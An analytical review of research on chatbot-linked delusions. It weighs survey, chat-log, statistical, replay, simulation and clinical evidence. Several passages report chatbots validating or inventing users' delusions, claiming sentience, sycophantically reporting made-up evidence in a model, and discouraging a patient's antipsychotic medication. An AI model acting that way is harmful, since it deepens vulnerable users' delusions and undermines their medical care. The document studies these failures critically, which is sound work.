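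This is weak evidence about delusional users. The study didn't measure delusions, and its sample of 766 may have contained nobody in a delusional spiral. Sycophancy may also work differently in depression and delusion. A flattering chatbot contradicts a depressed person who writes that they are worthless, but agrees with someone who writes that they have discovered faster-than-light travel. A scale that counts agreement as sycophancy could therefore find no difference for depression even if the difference for delusions is large. The poor prediction of depression doesn't carry over to delusions either, since a belief that a chatbot is sentient is probably much easier to recognize in writing than moderate depression.

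Some evidence also suggests that chatbots respond differently to people at higher psychological risk. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied one set of labels to conversations from three chatbots, then compared users by their levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness. GPT-4.1 asked higher-risk users fewer follow-up questions. Chu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and the GPT-4.1 data came from just 110 people in an organized study rather than from everyday use.

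Their other data came from donated Replika and Character.AI chats. They kept only 145 of the 553 transcripts, after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. These exclusions make sense for their purpose, but in research on delusions they could remove the beginning of a case like James's, which he now thinks started as a role-play.

### Companionship on Character.AI

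Dependence is harder to study than depression because people may not describe their own use accurately. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The researchers offered a $20 bonus for chat histories, and 237 people donated 464,687 messages.

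Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots. Yet 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship, and 92.9% of the donors had at least one conversation that an AI model classified as companionship. That last criterion is easy to meet, since donors gave about 20 sessions each and one was enough. Many of these sessions were also role-play, and someone who plays a character in love isn't necessarily looking for company.

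Zhang and colleagues also report that only 47.8% of the donors who did not name companionship as their main reason had such a conversation. This figure and the 92.9% cannot both be true, because that would require about 205 donors to have named companionship as their main reason, and only about 133 people in the whole survey did. The gap between stated and observed use is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

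People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27), while those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (−0.48). Zhang and colleagues also found the negative association with companionship when they used people's descriptions of the relationship (−0.32) or their donated chats (−0.27). They did not find the positive association with intensity in the donated chats.

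The intensity scale measures time spent, but also whether people are proud to use the chatbots and would be sorry to lose them, so it partly measures enthusiasm. The well-being score includes loneliness, social support and belonging, so people who seek a chatbot's company because they are lonely will score lower even if the chatbot has no effect on them. A single survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, which is why the 12-month follow-up of Character.AI users matters.

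### Correcting for who donates

Only 21% of the people surveyed donated their chats. Because everyone had answered the same questions, Zhang and colleagues could compare donors with those who kept their chats private. Donors had used the service for longer, were more often single and more willing to confide in chatbots. They also had lower well-being, which is the outcome the study was trying to explain. The paper's text describes donors as more intensive users, but its regression table shows they were less intensive.

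Such differences can distort the results. Suppose that happy people in chatbot relationships find their chats too intimate to share, while unhappy ones share them in the hope of helping research. Companionship would then look worse among donors than among users in general. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this kind of bias with a Heckman selection model. In its two-step form, it works like this:

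1. Use everyone in the survey to estimate each person's chance of donating. Zhang and colleagues based this on age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform. The result is a score z for each person, which the normal distribution converts into a probability, Φ(z).
2. For each donor, calculate how strong their unmeasured inclination to donate is likely to have been. The formula is λ = φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the height of the bell curve at z. A donor with a 90% predicted chance needed little extra inclination, so λ is about 0.2. For a donor with a 10% chance it is about 1.75.
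3. Add λ to the regression that explains well-being among the donors. If unexpected donors are also unexpectedly unhappy, λ absorbs this pattern, and the estimate for companionship should no longer reflect it.

The method assumes that the unmeasured influences on donating and on well-being follow a joint normal distribution. To avoid relying on this assumption alone, researchers need a variable that affects whether people donate but not their well-being. Zhang and colleagues had no such variable, because every variable they used to predict donation also appears in their regression for well-being. Their correction therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution. They also left out willingness to confide and intensity of use, two of the strongest predictors of donation in their own data.

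The corrected model estimates baseline well-being much less precisely than the main survey model, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 6.71 compared with 4.31 to 4.83. The negative association between companionship and well-being is more credible than this imprecision suggests, because it also appears in the survey answers of all 1,131 people, which don't depend on who donated their chat logs.

A future study could solve much of the problem by randomly assigning half of its participants to be offered $10 for their chats and the other half $30. The larger payment should bring in more donors. This would not correct for people choosing which conversations to share. Character.AI donors chose which chats to send and could remove sensitive passages first.

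Researchers who recruit people because of harm cannot use this correction. Its first step requires information about people who declined to donate, and nobody has a list of the affected users who saw the appeal for logs but didn't donate.

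## Can a log show that the chatbot drove the user's beliefs?

A log shows the order of messages, but order alone doesn't establish that one message caused another. Moore and colleagues used this order in a simple analysis of the 19 affected users' logs. For each message, they counted how many more messages followed in the same conversation, then compared messages that had a given code, such as romantic interest, with messages that did not. Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

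Declarations of love may keep people talking, but a user's rising involvement could also produce both the declaration and the long conversation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a recipe at lunch and they exchange six messages. On Saturday night, the same person is lonely, has hours to spare, and exchanges 300 messages with it. They tell the chatbot they love it at message 30, and another 270 messages follow, but they would probably have stayed up talking even if they hadn't said it.

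The analysis also relies less on the order of events than it seems to. Moore and colleagues controlled for each message's relative position in the conversation. A message 10% of the way through a 300-message conversation has 270 messages after it, and one 10% of the way through a 30-message conversation has 27. At any relative position, the number of remaining messages is proportional to the total length, so the result mostly means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. A better test would compare how much longer conversations lasted after their 30th message, depending on whether a romantic message had just appeared. Even then, the user's loneliness that evening could explain both the romantic message and the longer conversation.

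The regression supports the statement in Moore and colleagues' abstract that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement", but not the statement in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

### Two accounts of the same log

The same difficulty arises with beliefs. According to the feedback-loop hypothesis, a user brings up a false idea, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more convinced and returns with a bolder version. Mehta and colleagues credit this account to Dohnány and colleagues and liken the loop to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* quotes a researcher who thinks the loop may sustain delusions "in a way we have not seen before".

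The rival account is that technology only supplies the content of delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper on the delusion of an "influencing machine", with invisible wires running to the patient's bed. Radio and television later appeared in delusions too, without necessarily causing them. On this view, many affected users would have become deluded in 2025 even without chatbots, but about something else.

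A log can sometimes show where the content of a delusion came from. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes validation, in which a chatbot accepts the user's delusional premise, from elaboration, in which it adds delusional content the user had not provided. In one of the 19 logs, the chatbot came up with a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then developed with it. That user would almost certainly not have believed in Stillness Wave Theory without the chatbot. This is consistent with the rival account too. The two accounts differ on whether, without the chatbot, the user would have been deluded at all, or as severely.

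### A model of who influences whom

Mehta and colleagues tried to separate the two accounts statistically in a paper they posted in April 2026 and later revised. They reduced each message to a yes-or-no label for whether it endorsed a delusion. From these labels they estimated four influences: the chatbot's on the user, the user's on the chatbot, the user's earlier messages on their later ones, and the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

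In their model, each delusional message gives a push that fades with time. If another delusional message arrives before the first push has faded, the two add up. For the user's messages, the model is:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated push from the chatbot's delusional messages, and z₂ is the push from the user's own. The two β coefficients set how much each push counts. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding a fixed amount multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. At each of the user's turns, the model updates both pushes:

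new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages)

A larger λ means that influence fades faster. Every conversation starts from zero.

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot influences the user at all by refitting the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. They compared the two versions with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable the actual labels are under the fuller model. The statistic was 2,988. Because the fuller model has three extra parameters, a value of about 16 would have been significant at the 0.001 level.

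The statistic grows with the amount of data, so this result does not mean that the influence is large. Across the users' 180,921 messages, the fuller model gave the label that occurred only about 0.8% more probability per message on average (e^(1,494/180,921) ≈ 1.008).

The table gives the average estimates. The last column applies the model's formula to a single delusional message, with no others before it.

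| Pathway | Coefficient β | Half-life, in turns | Chance that the next message is delusional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | Rises from 4.8% to 7.9% |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | Rises from 4.8% to 9.8% |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | Rises from 7.1% to 21% |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | Rises from 7.1% to 17% |

The coefficients are easy to misread. The average user baseline is −2.98, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^2.98), or 4.8%. Adding 1.25 to it would give 15%. But the formula in the paper's appendix shrinks each push before it first takes effect. With λ at 0.86, only 42% of the push is left by the user's next message:

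1.25 × e^(−0.86) ≈ 0.53

The log-odds therefore rise to −2.45 and the probability to 7.9%. If neither side writes anything else delusional, the probability falls to 6.0% for the following message and 5.3% for the one after. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every message and the user never did, the user's probability would level off at about 11%.

In the long run, the user's own earlier messages predict further delusional messages more strongly than the chatbot's do. After a long unbroken run of delusional messages from the user, the model's estimated chance of another is about 51% if the chatbot has endorsed no delusions, and about 72% if it has endorsed one every time.

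The strongest pathway on average was the chatbot's influence on itself. After a long run of delusional replies, the next reply has about an 81% chance of being delusional, even if the user has written nothing delusional. Mehta and colleagues attribute this pathway to the chatbot staying consistent with its own earlier replies, rather than to sycophancy, which they say public discussion mostly blames. They conclude that safety tests should also check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply.

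### Prediction and cause

Mehta and colleagues' approach builds on an idea from the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if the past of both predicts the second better than the second's past alone. A falling barometer improves a weather forecast even for someone who knows yesterday's weather, so barometer readings Granger-cause storms. But holding the needle still would not prevent a storm, because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that dependence over time is necessary but not sufficient for a causal effect.

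In these logs, an unfolding manic episode could influence both the chatbot's messages and the user's later ones. The statistical model gives each person a single baseline for the whole log, so it can't represent a temporary change in the person's state, even though one log spans 1,006 days.

A chatbot can seem to more than triple the risk that a user's next message is delusional even when it has no influence on the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has equally many good and bad days. Whatever the chatbot writes, 40% of the user's messages are delusional on bad days and 2% on good days. The chatbot's replies match the general tone, and they endorse delusions 60% of the time on bad days and 5% on good days. Now consider only the moments when the user's latest message was not delusional. If the chatbot's reply endorses a delusion, the user's next message will be delusional 35%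 of the time, compared with 10% if it does not, because most endorsements happen on bad days.

Mehta and colleagues' model should do better than this because it uses all the user's earlier messages in the conversation, which give more evidence of what kind of day it is. But errors in Gemini's labels make that history less accurate. If Gemini misses a delusional message but catches the chatbot's endorsement of it, the statistical model will attribute to the chatbot a state that the user was already in.

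A shared topic can mislead in the same way. The user and the chatbot may both write delusional messages in a conversation about awakening, while neither will in one about a tax return. Giving each conversation its own baseline would remove part of this problem. Mehta and colleagues plan to release the labels, so others could try it, but not the timestamps, which researchers would need to follow an episode over several days or identify sleepless nights.

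The labelling may also make the chatbot appear to influence the user, because Gemini saw the three messages before each user message, and these normally include the chatbot's last two replies. If the user writes "yes, go on", Gemini may label this as delusional after a delusional reply but not after a recipe. Gemini was told to judge the message itself and use the earlier ones only to clarify its meaning, but a short answer means little on its own. At the estimated rate of decay, 82% of a chatbot message's total influence falls on the user's next two messages, and Gemini could still see the chatbot's message when it labelled those two. The human raters saw the same context, so their agreement with Gemini does not rule this out. Researchers could check by relabelling a sample of user messages with the chatbot's replies hidden.

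The 19 logs also leave out people who received similar replies and were not influenced by them, so the estimated influence is probably too high for users in general.

Mehta and colleagues concede much of this. They limit their findings to their sample and note that their model treats the labels as correct. They also say that the labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed or how firmly they believed it. They mainly defend their method by arguing that deliberately inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, and that evidence about timing is better than anecdotes or correlations that ignore timing.

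That is a reasonable defence, and the result counts against the simplest version of the rival account, in which the chatbot's messages don't help predict what the user will write next. In another version, an illness drives both sides of the conversation. Neither of the two models that Mehta and colleagues compared includes such an illness, so the result does not count against that version. In the paper, they describe their findings as the first quantitative evidence that feedback loops can form. On their project page, they call the findings "consistent with feedback loops", which is closer to what the test can support.

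Even if the influence is real, the estimate does not show which reply would have helped, because the model compares endorsements of a delusion with all other messages, from flat contradictions to changes of subject. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, and they leave the effects of refusals and corrections to future work.

### Replaying the conversation

Experiments on the chatbot's side of the exchange are much easier, because researchers can send the same history to several models without harming anyone. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used 589 passages from affected users' logs, most of them about 20 messages long. At each user message, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and scored its reply. They then discarded that reply, put the original chatbot's reply back in the history, and moved on to the next user message.

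Given these histories, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. Every model received the same user messages, so the differences must come from the models. This causal evidence shows that a delusional user does not force a chatbot to agree.

Moore and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages raised the chatbot's rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after they adjusted for how often it had already behaved that way in the conversation.

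Nicholls and colleagues found that a longer history can also make a chatbot safer. One researcher spent 116 turns with GPT-5 Instant playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The team then tested five models with none of this history, the first 50 turns or all of it, using messages such as one describing a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Raters who did not know which model had written each reply scored the reply from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

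GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 without the conversation history to 2.12 with all of it. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after the first 50 turns, and its replies began to include Lee's earlier statements as reasons for concern. The study used one invented conversation and generally collected one reply per test message. The later turns were also more extreme, so length alone may not explain the changes.

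Replays could test the chatbot's influence on itself, the strongest pathway in Mehta and colleagues' model. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares the replies a model writes with the full conversation history to those it writes after researchers remove its own earlier messages. It gives examples from mathematics, coding and creative writing in which an earlier mistake carries over into later replies only when the model's own messages are left in. Doing the same with the affected users' logs would help show how much of the pathway comes from the chatbot's earlier messages influencing its later ones, and how much from the messages sharing a topic.

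None of this measures how a reply affects a person. If GPT-5.4 advises a user to see a doctor, the log contains no response to that advice because the user never received it, and the next message in the log is their reply to the original chatbot. *DelusionEval* therefore has to stop after each reply and return to the recorded conversation.

Researchers can avoid this by inventing the user, but then they have to decide how the user behaves. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave fifteen models the same 30-message script, in which a simulated user gradually becomes psychotic. This user gets worse even if the chatbot's replies are excellent. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a language model plays the user and can react to what the chatbot writes. The researchers ran each character with and without delusional content at matched levels of distress, to isolate how the delusion changes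 the chatbot's behaviour. *AI Psychosis* had GPT-5 play Reddit users, with instructions to copy each person's style in one to three sentences. If a simulated user like this becomes more delusional, we learn how one language model responds to another, but a person might follow the chatbot's lead more or less readily.

Replays may also misrepresent the product people used. Most of these tests use an API, a connection meant for software, instead of the ordinary chat window. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 and found large differences. Nicholls and colleagues report that the same researchers saw one model's safety behaviour reverse when they retested it two months later. A replay today therefore cannot establish exactly how a chatbot would have answered a particular user in 2025.

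### Can a careful reasoner spiral?

One argument for the rival account is that a healthy person would not come to believe such things just because a chatbot agreed with them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, challenge this with a mathematical model. Their user reasons perfectly from the evidence but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. She is undecided between two answers to a question, one true and one false, and each round of conversation has four steps:

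1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% confident in an answer, she states that answer with a probability of 70%.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it is made up.
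4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. Because 1.5^12 is about 130, she needs 12 more misleading reports than correct ones to go from undecided to over 99% confident in the false answer. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. Spirals almost never occurred with an impartial chatbot but occurred in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even when one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

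Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduces the risk but does not remove it. If the user states the false opinion, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can support it unless both pieces of evidence count against it. This happens with probability 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%, so the user hears true evidence for a false belief 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would give her such evidence only 40% of the time.

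Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often it is. She spirals much less often than a user who doesn't know this, but when between 10% and 50% of replies are sycophantic, she still spirals more often than she would with an impartial chatbot. When sycophancy is more frequent, she notices it and stops trusting the replies.

The model shows that a feedback loop can work without illness or faulty reasoning. A spiral in a log is therefore weak evidence that the user was already ill. The model does not establish whether the loop operated in any real conversation, and its assumptions make spirals easier in some ways than they would be in real life.

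The most important of these assumptions is that the user starts out undecided. Few people start out believing there is a 50% chance that they have discovered faster-than-light travel. A user who initially gave the false answer one chance in 1,000 would need 29 more misleading reports than correct ones to become 99% confident in it. At first, she would also voice the false opinion only about once in 1,000 rounds, so a sycophantic chatbot would nearly always support the truth. Chandra and colleagues say that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals but leaves the differences between conditions the same.

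They also argue that real people cannot be more resistant than their ideal reasoner. But someone who ignores the chatbot is safer than a reasoner who learns from every reply. The simulated user also has no other source of information, whereas Brooks could check his theory with Gemini.

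## What do clinical cases and health records add?

A doctor who examines an affected user can learn things that a chat log rarely contains, such as how much the person had slept, which drugs they had taken and whether any delusions went away with treatment. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on both the chats and the medical history of Ms. A, the UCSF patient who believed that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself.

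### Patients whose doctors read the chats

Ms. A was 26, worked in medicine and understood how language models function. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate, but she had never been psychotic or manic. She first used ChatGPT after being on call had left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". During another sleepless night, she gave it details about her brother and urged it to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and it later wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." A few hours later, she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and jumping from one idea to the next.

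A reader with only the chats would see a chatbot encouraging a grieving woman's delusion. Her history shows that she had already lost a night's sleep before she sent the first message, so ChatGPT can't have caused that sleep loss. Her rapid speech and racing ideas also suggested mania. Her doctors discharged her with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis and noted that bipolar disorder still had to be ruled out.

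Lost sleep makes it hard to judge cause. It may be an early sign of mania that leads to a night of chatting, which would be reverse causation, but a chatbot that keeps someone awake could also help bring the mania on. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who said she would "stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it". Her parents found thousands of messages, which began three months before they took her to hospital. By then she had gone a week without sleep, probably had a viral infection and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Timestamps in a chat log can show that a person was awake at 4 a.m., but not what was keeping them awake.

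In a case from England, the transcript and the medical history suggest different causes for a man's psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. A week before he was treated, he had taken about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms at an event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and he had then slept about five hours in six nights. He gave his doctors a transcript that began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department. In it, GPT-4o wrote that he was expanding, not broken, and that outsiders could mistake his awakening for mania. It also gave him sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

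Doctors diagnosed one ChatGPT user with a manic episode caused by drugs, and they describe any contribution from the chatbot as "speculative". Someone with only the transcript could easily conclude that ChatGPT had talked a healthy man into psychosis.

The transcript is better evidence for a narrower claim, that the chatbot interfered with his treatment. The chatbot discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. He might have refused anyway, since he turned down olanzapine again weeks later at another hospital. Shah and Morrin mention no chatbot advice then.

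*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports a similar problem in a 19-year-old man whose psychosis had improved little after six weeks of medication. He was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. According to a summary of the case in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), the chatbot endorsed his fear that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him not to take his medicine. He improved after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections, although they also taught him about his illness and helped him rebuild contact with other people.

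### How doctors judge cause in one patient

When doctors suspect that a drug has harmed a patient, they ask whether the problem began after the first dose and whether anything else could explain it. They also check whether the problem fades when the patient stops taking the drug (dechallenge) and returns when the patient resumes (rechallenge). If a rash appears two days after someone starts an antibiotic, clears when they stop and comes back with the next course, the antibiotic is very probably the cause. This reasoning works because little else has changed and because rashes don't usually come and go in step with a patient's doses.

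Ms. A's history seems to pass these tests. She became psychotic after using ChatGPT intensively, recovered in hospital, went back to it and relapsed three months later. But several other things changed at the same times:

| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Severe loss | Medication for sleep as needed | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
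| Antidepressant | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Taking it | Stopped |
| ChatGPT | Heavy use, with encouragement | No use reported | Heavy use, with little encouragement |

Her recovery and relapse therefore cannot show which of these mattered. The chats also weaken the case that ChatGPT contributed to the second episode. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues say this supports the possibility that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. They are more confident about the first episode, and think chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions then. As with the user who believed in Stillness Wave Theory, the log is better evidence of where her beliefs came from than of whether she would have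 stayed well without ChatGPT.

Shah and Morrin's patient improved under a care plan that included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He had also stopped taking recreational drugs, started olanzapine and begun to sleep. Shah and Morrin do not report a return to heavy chatbot use, so there was no rechallenge, and it would be unethical for a doctor to arrange one.

Events months later can also change the judgement. Aquilina's patient recovered from her mania within three weeks but had a depressive episode about two months after she first fell ill, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Mood disorders ran in her family, so she might have fallen ill at some point even without the chatbot.

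Other cases have fewer alternative explanations. A Danish student became manic during eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use and believed that he belonged to a secret movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs. He took no drugs, had no personal or family history of mental illness and generally slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. However, he was under strain from an unfinished thesis and serious illness in the family. He and his psychiatrists think he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT.

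Their view is reasonable, but the absence of known risk factors doesn't prove the chatbot was responsible. Many people have a first manic episode in their twenties without an obvious trigger. Dechallenge can't help here because he kept using ChatGPT in hospital while his symptoms seemed to ease. Even that improvement is doubtful, since he later said he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get discharged.

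### Searching the records

Doctors tend to publish the cases they find striking, whereas researchers who search health records can at least say how many patients' records they searched. Aarhus University's *New research* describes one such search, which covered the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients.

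Two researchers read those notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The researchers emphasize that they have not documented a direct causal link.

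In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt. They found 73 with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned some involvement with AI. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, and the remaining 17 had used chatbots for harmless purposes such as finding recipes.

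The Danish researchers found possible harm in one patient in about 1,400, and Bergson and colleagues found it in one in about 7,700 (0.013%) at Vanderbilt. The two searches counted different things, and the Danish figure for delusions alone, 11 in 53,974 (0.02%), is much closer to the Vanderbilt figure. Neither is a rate of harm among chatbot users, because both denominators include patients who never used a chatbot. The Vanderbilt denominator also includes everyone treated for anxiety or depression, though only people with psychosis could count as cases. If, for illustration, one in 20 of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would be 0.26% of that group. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with figures from OpenAI, but those describe active users in a given week.

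They also classified the 28 cases by the part the chatbot seemed to have played. In 18 it had amplified existing symptoms, in six it had become the object of the delusion, and in three it had apparently triggered symptoms in someone previously healthy. The remaining case fitted none of these categories. The raters agreed on 83.3% of the judgements, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.68 if both used the categories in those proportions. But they were classifying clinicians' descriptions of the patients, and had no chat logs to check those descriptions against.

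Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. The odds ratio is about 7, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 31. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of taking psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, so this result isn't evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. A first psychotic episode can follow other mental illness, as it did for Ms. A.

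Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. The pattern could also come from how clinicians write their notes. When a patient first becomes psychotic, clinicians usually take a long history and ask what has changed recently. Someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years may get only a brief entry about medication, even if they talk to a chatbot every night.

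The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes AI psychosis as "an infrequent but real phenomenon". It is real in the sense that clinicians see patients whose psychosis seems to have worsened as they used a chatbot, but Bergson and colleagues say in the published version that their design cannot establish causation.

### Why the counts depend on who asks

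A case appears in these searches only if the patient used a chatbot, a clinician learned of it, and someone recorded it in searchable words. This creates ascertainment bias, because the chance of finding a case depends on more than whether it exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots have worsened the delusions of 100 patients in a hospital. If clinicians ask a quarter of them about chatbots, 60% of those asked say yes, and 80% of those answers are recorded in searchable words, the search finds 12 cases. If clinicians start asking half of the patients, it finds 24, although no more patients have been harmed.

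Patients seem to use chatbots far more often than clinicians record in their notes. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked new patients at a German psychotherapy clinic whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) said they had. In the Danish records, only 0.23% of patients had a note that mentioned chatbots for any reason. The German patients answered later, between October 2025 and March 2026, and people who seek psychotherapy may differ from other psychiatric patients, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

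Many users don't volunteer that they use chatbots either. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Parallel Consultation*, cite a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. They add that clinicians do not yet routinely ask about AI at a first appointment.

Health records may contain little about a patient's chatbot use even when the patient mentions it. When the Danish student arrived at hospital, he said some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, but the staff did not pursue it. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about similar cases abroad and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the full log, which showed how grandiose his beliefs had been, and diagnosed a single manic episode. Until then, the doctors had also been considering a different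 psychotic disorder.

Publicity can also raise the numbers. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the Danish research group, thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the increase in notes about chatbots. According to Psychiatric News, the Vanderbilt clinicians searched their records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. They may therefore have asked about chatbots more than clinicians elsewhere did.

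Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg". Health records very likely do miss most chatbot use among patients, and they may miss most of the harm too. But a clinician who has read about AI psychosis may also blame a chatbot that played no part, particularly if the patient's delusion is about AI. A count of harms based on these records could therefore be too low or too high.

### What users and their relatives report

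The source of a report matters just as much outside hospitals. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues analysed 185 accounts submitted through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95, and the other 90 came from people who knew one, mostly close relatives and partners. Clinicians read each account and found a clear description of delusions in 102 (55.1%), though their agreement on this was only moderate (kappa 0.52).

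| Feature in the account | Users writing about themselves | Relatives, partners and others |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |

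Users and the people close to them each report more of what they are well placed to see. People who don't recognize that they are ill (a loss of insight) are unlikely to report this, but their partners notice it, as well as when they stop seeing friends. Users know what the chatbot wrote and how it feels to be unable to stop, while a relative may never have read the chats. Both groups report hospital admission about equally often, perhaps because it is a definite event that everyone involved would know about.

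The forms account for some of the differences. Relatives were asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, which made them much more likely to mention isolation. Nobody asked them about earlier diagnoses, so the figure of 32.4% for previous mental illness across all 185 accounts is almost certainly too low. Among the users who described their own history, more than half had a diagnosis.

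The two groups also describe different people. Relatives may be more likely to write when the case is severe, and only they could report the four suicides. The users tended to be younger, with a median age of 30 compared with 38, and 12 of them were under 18. Researchers would need accounts of the same case from both the user and a relative to find out how much of the gap comes from perspective and how much from severity.

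The combined percentages therefore depend on who filled in the form. Loss of insight appears in 40.5% of the 185 accounts. If relatives had submitted 150 of them and the rate within each group had stayed the same, the figure would have been 53%.

### Reports as a warning system

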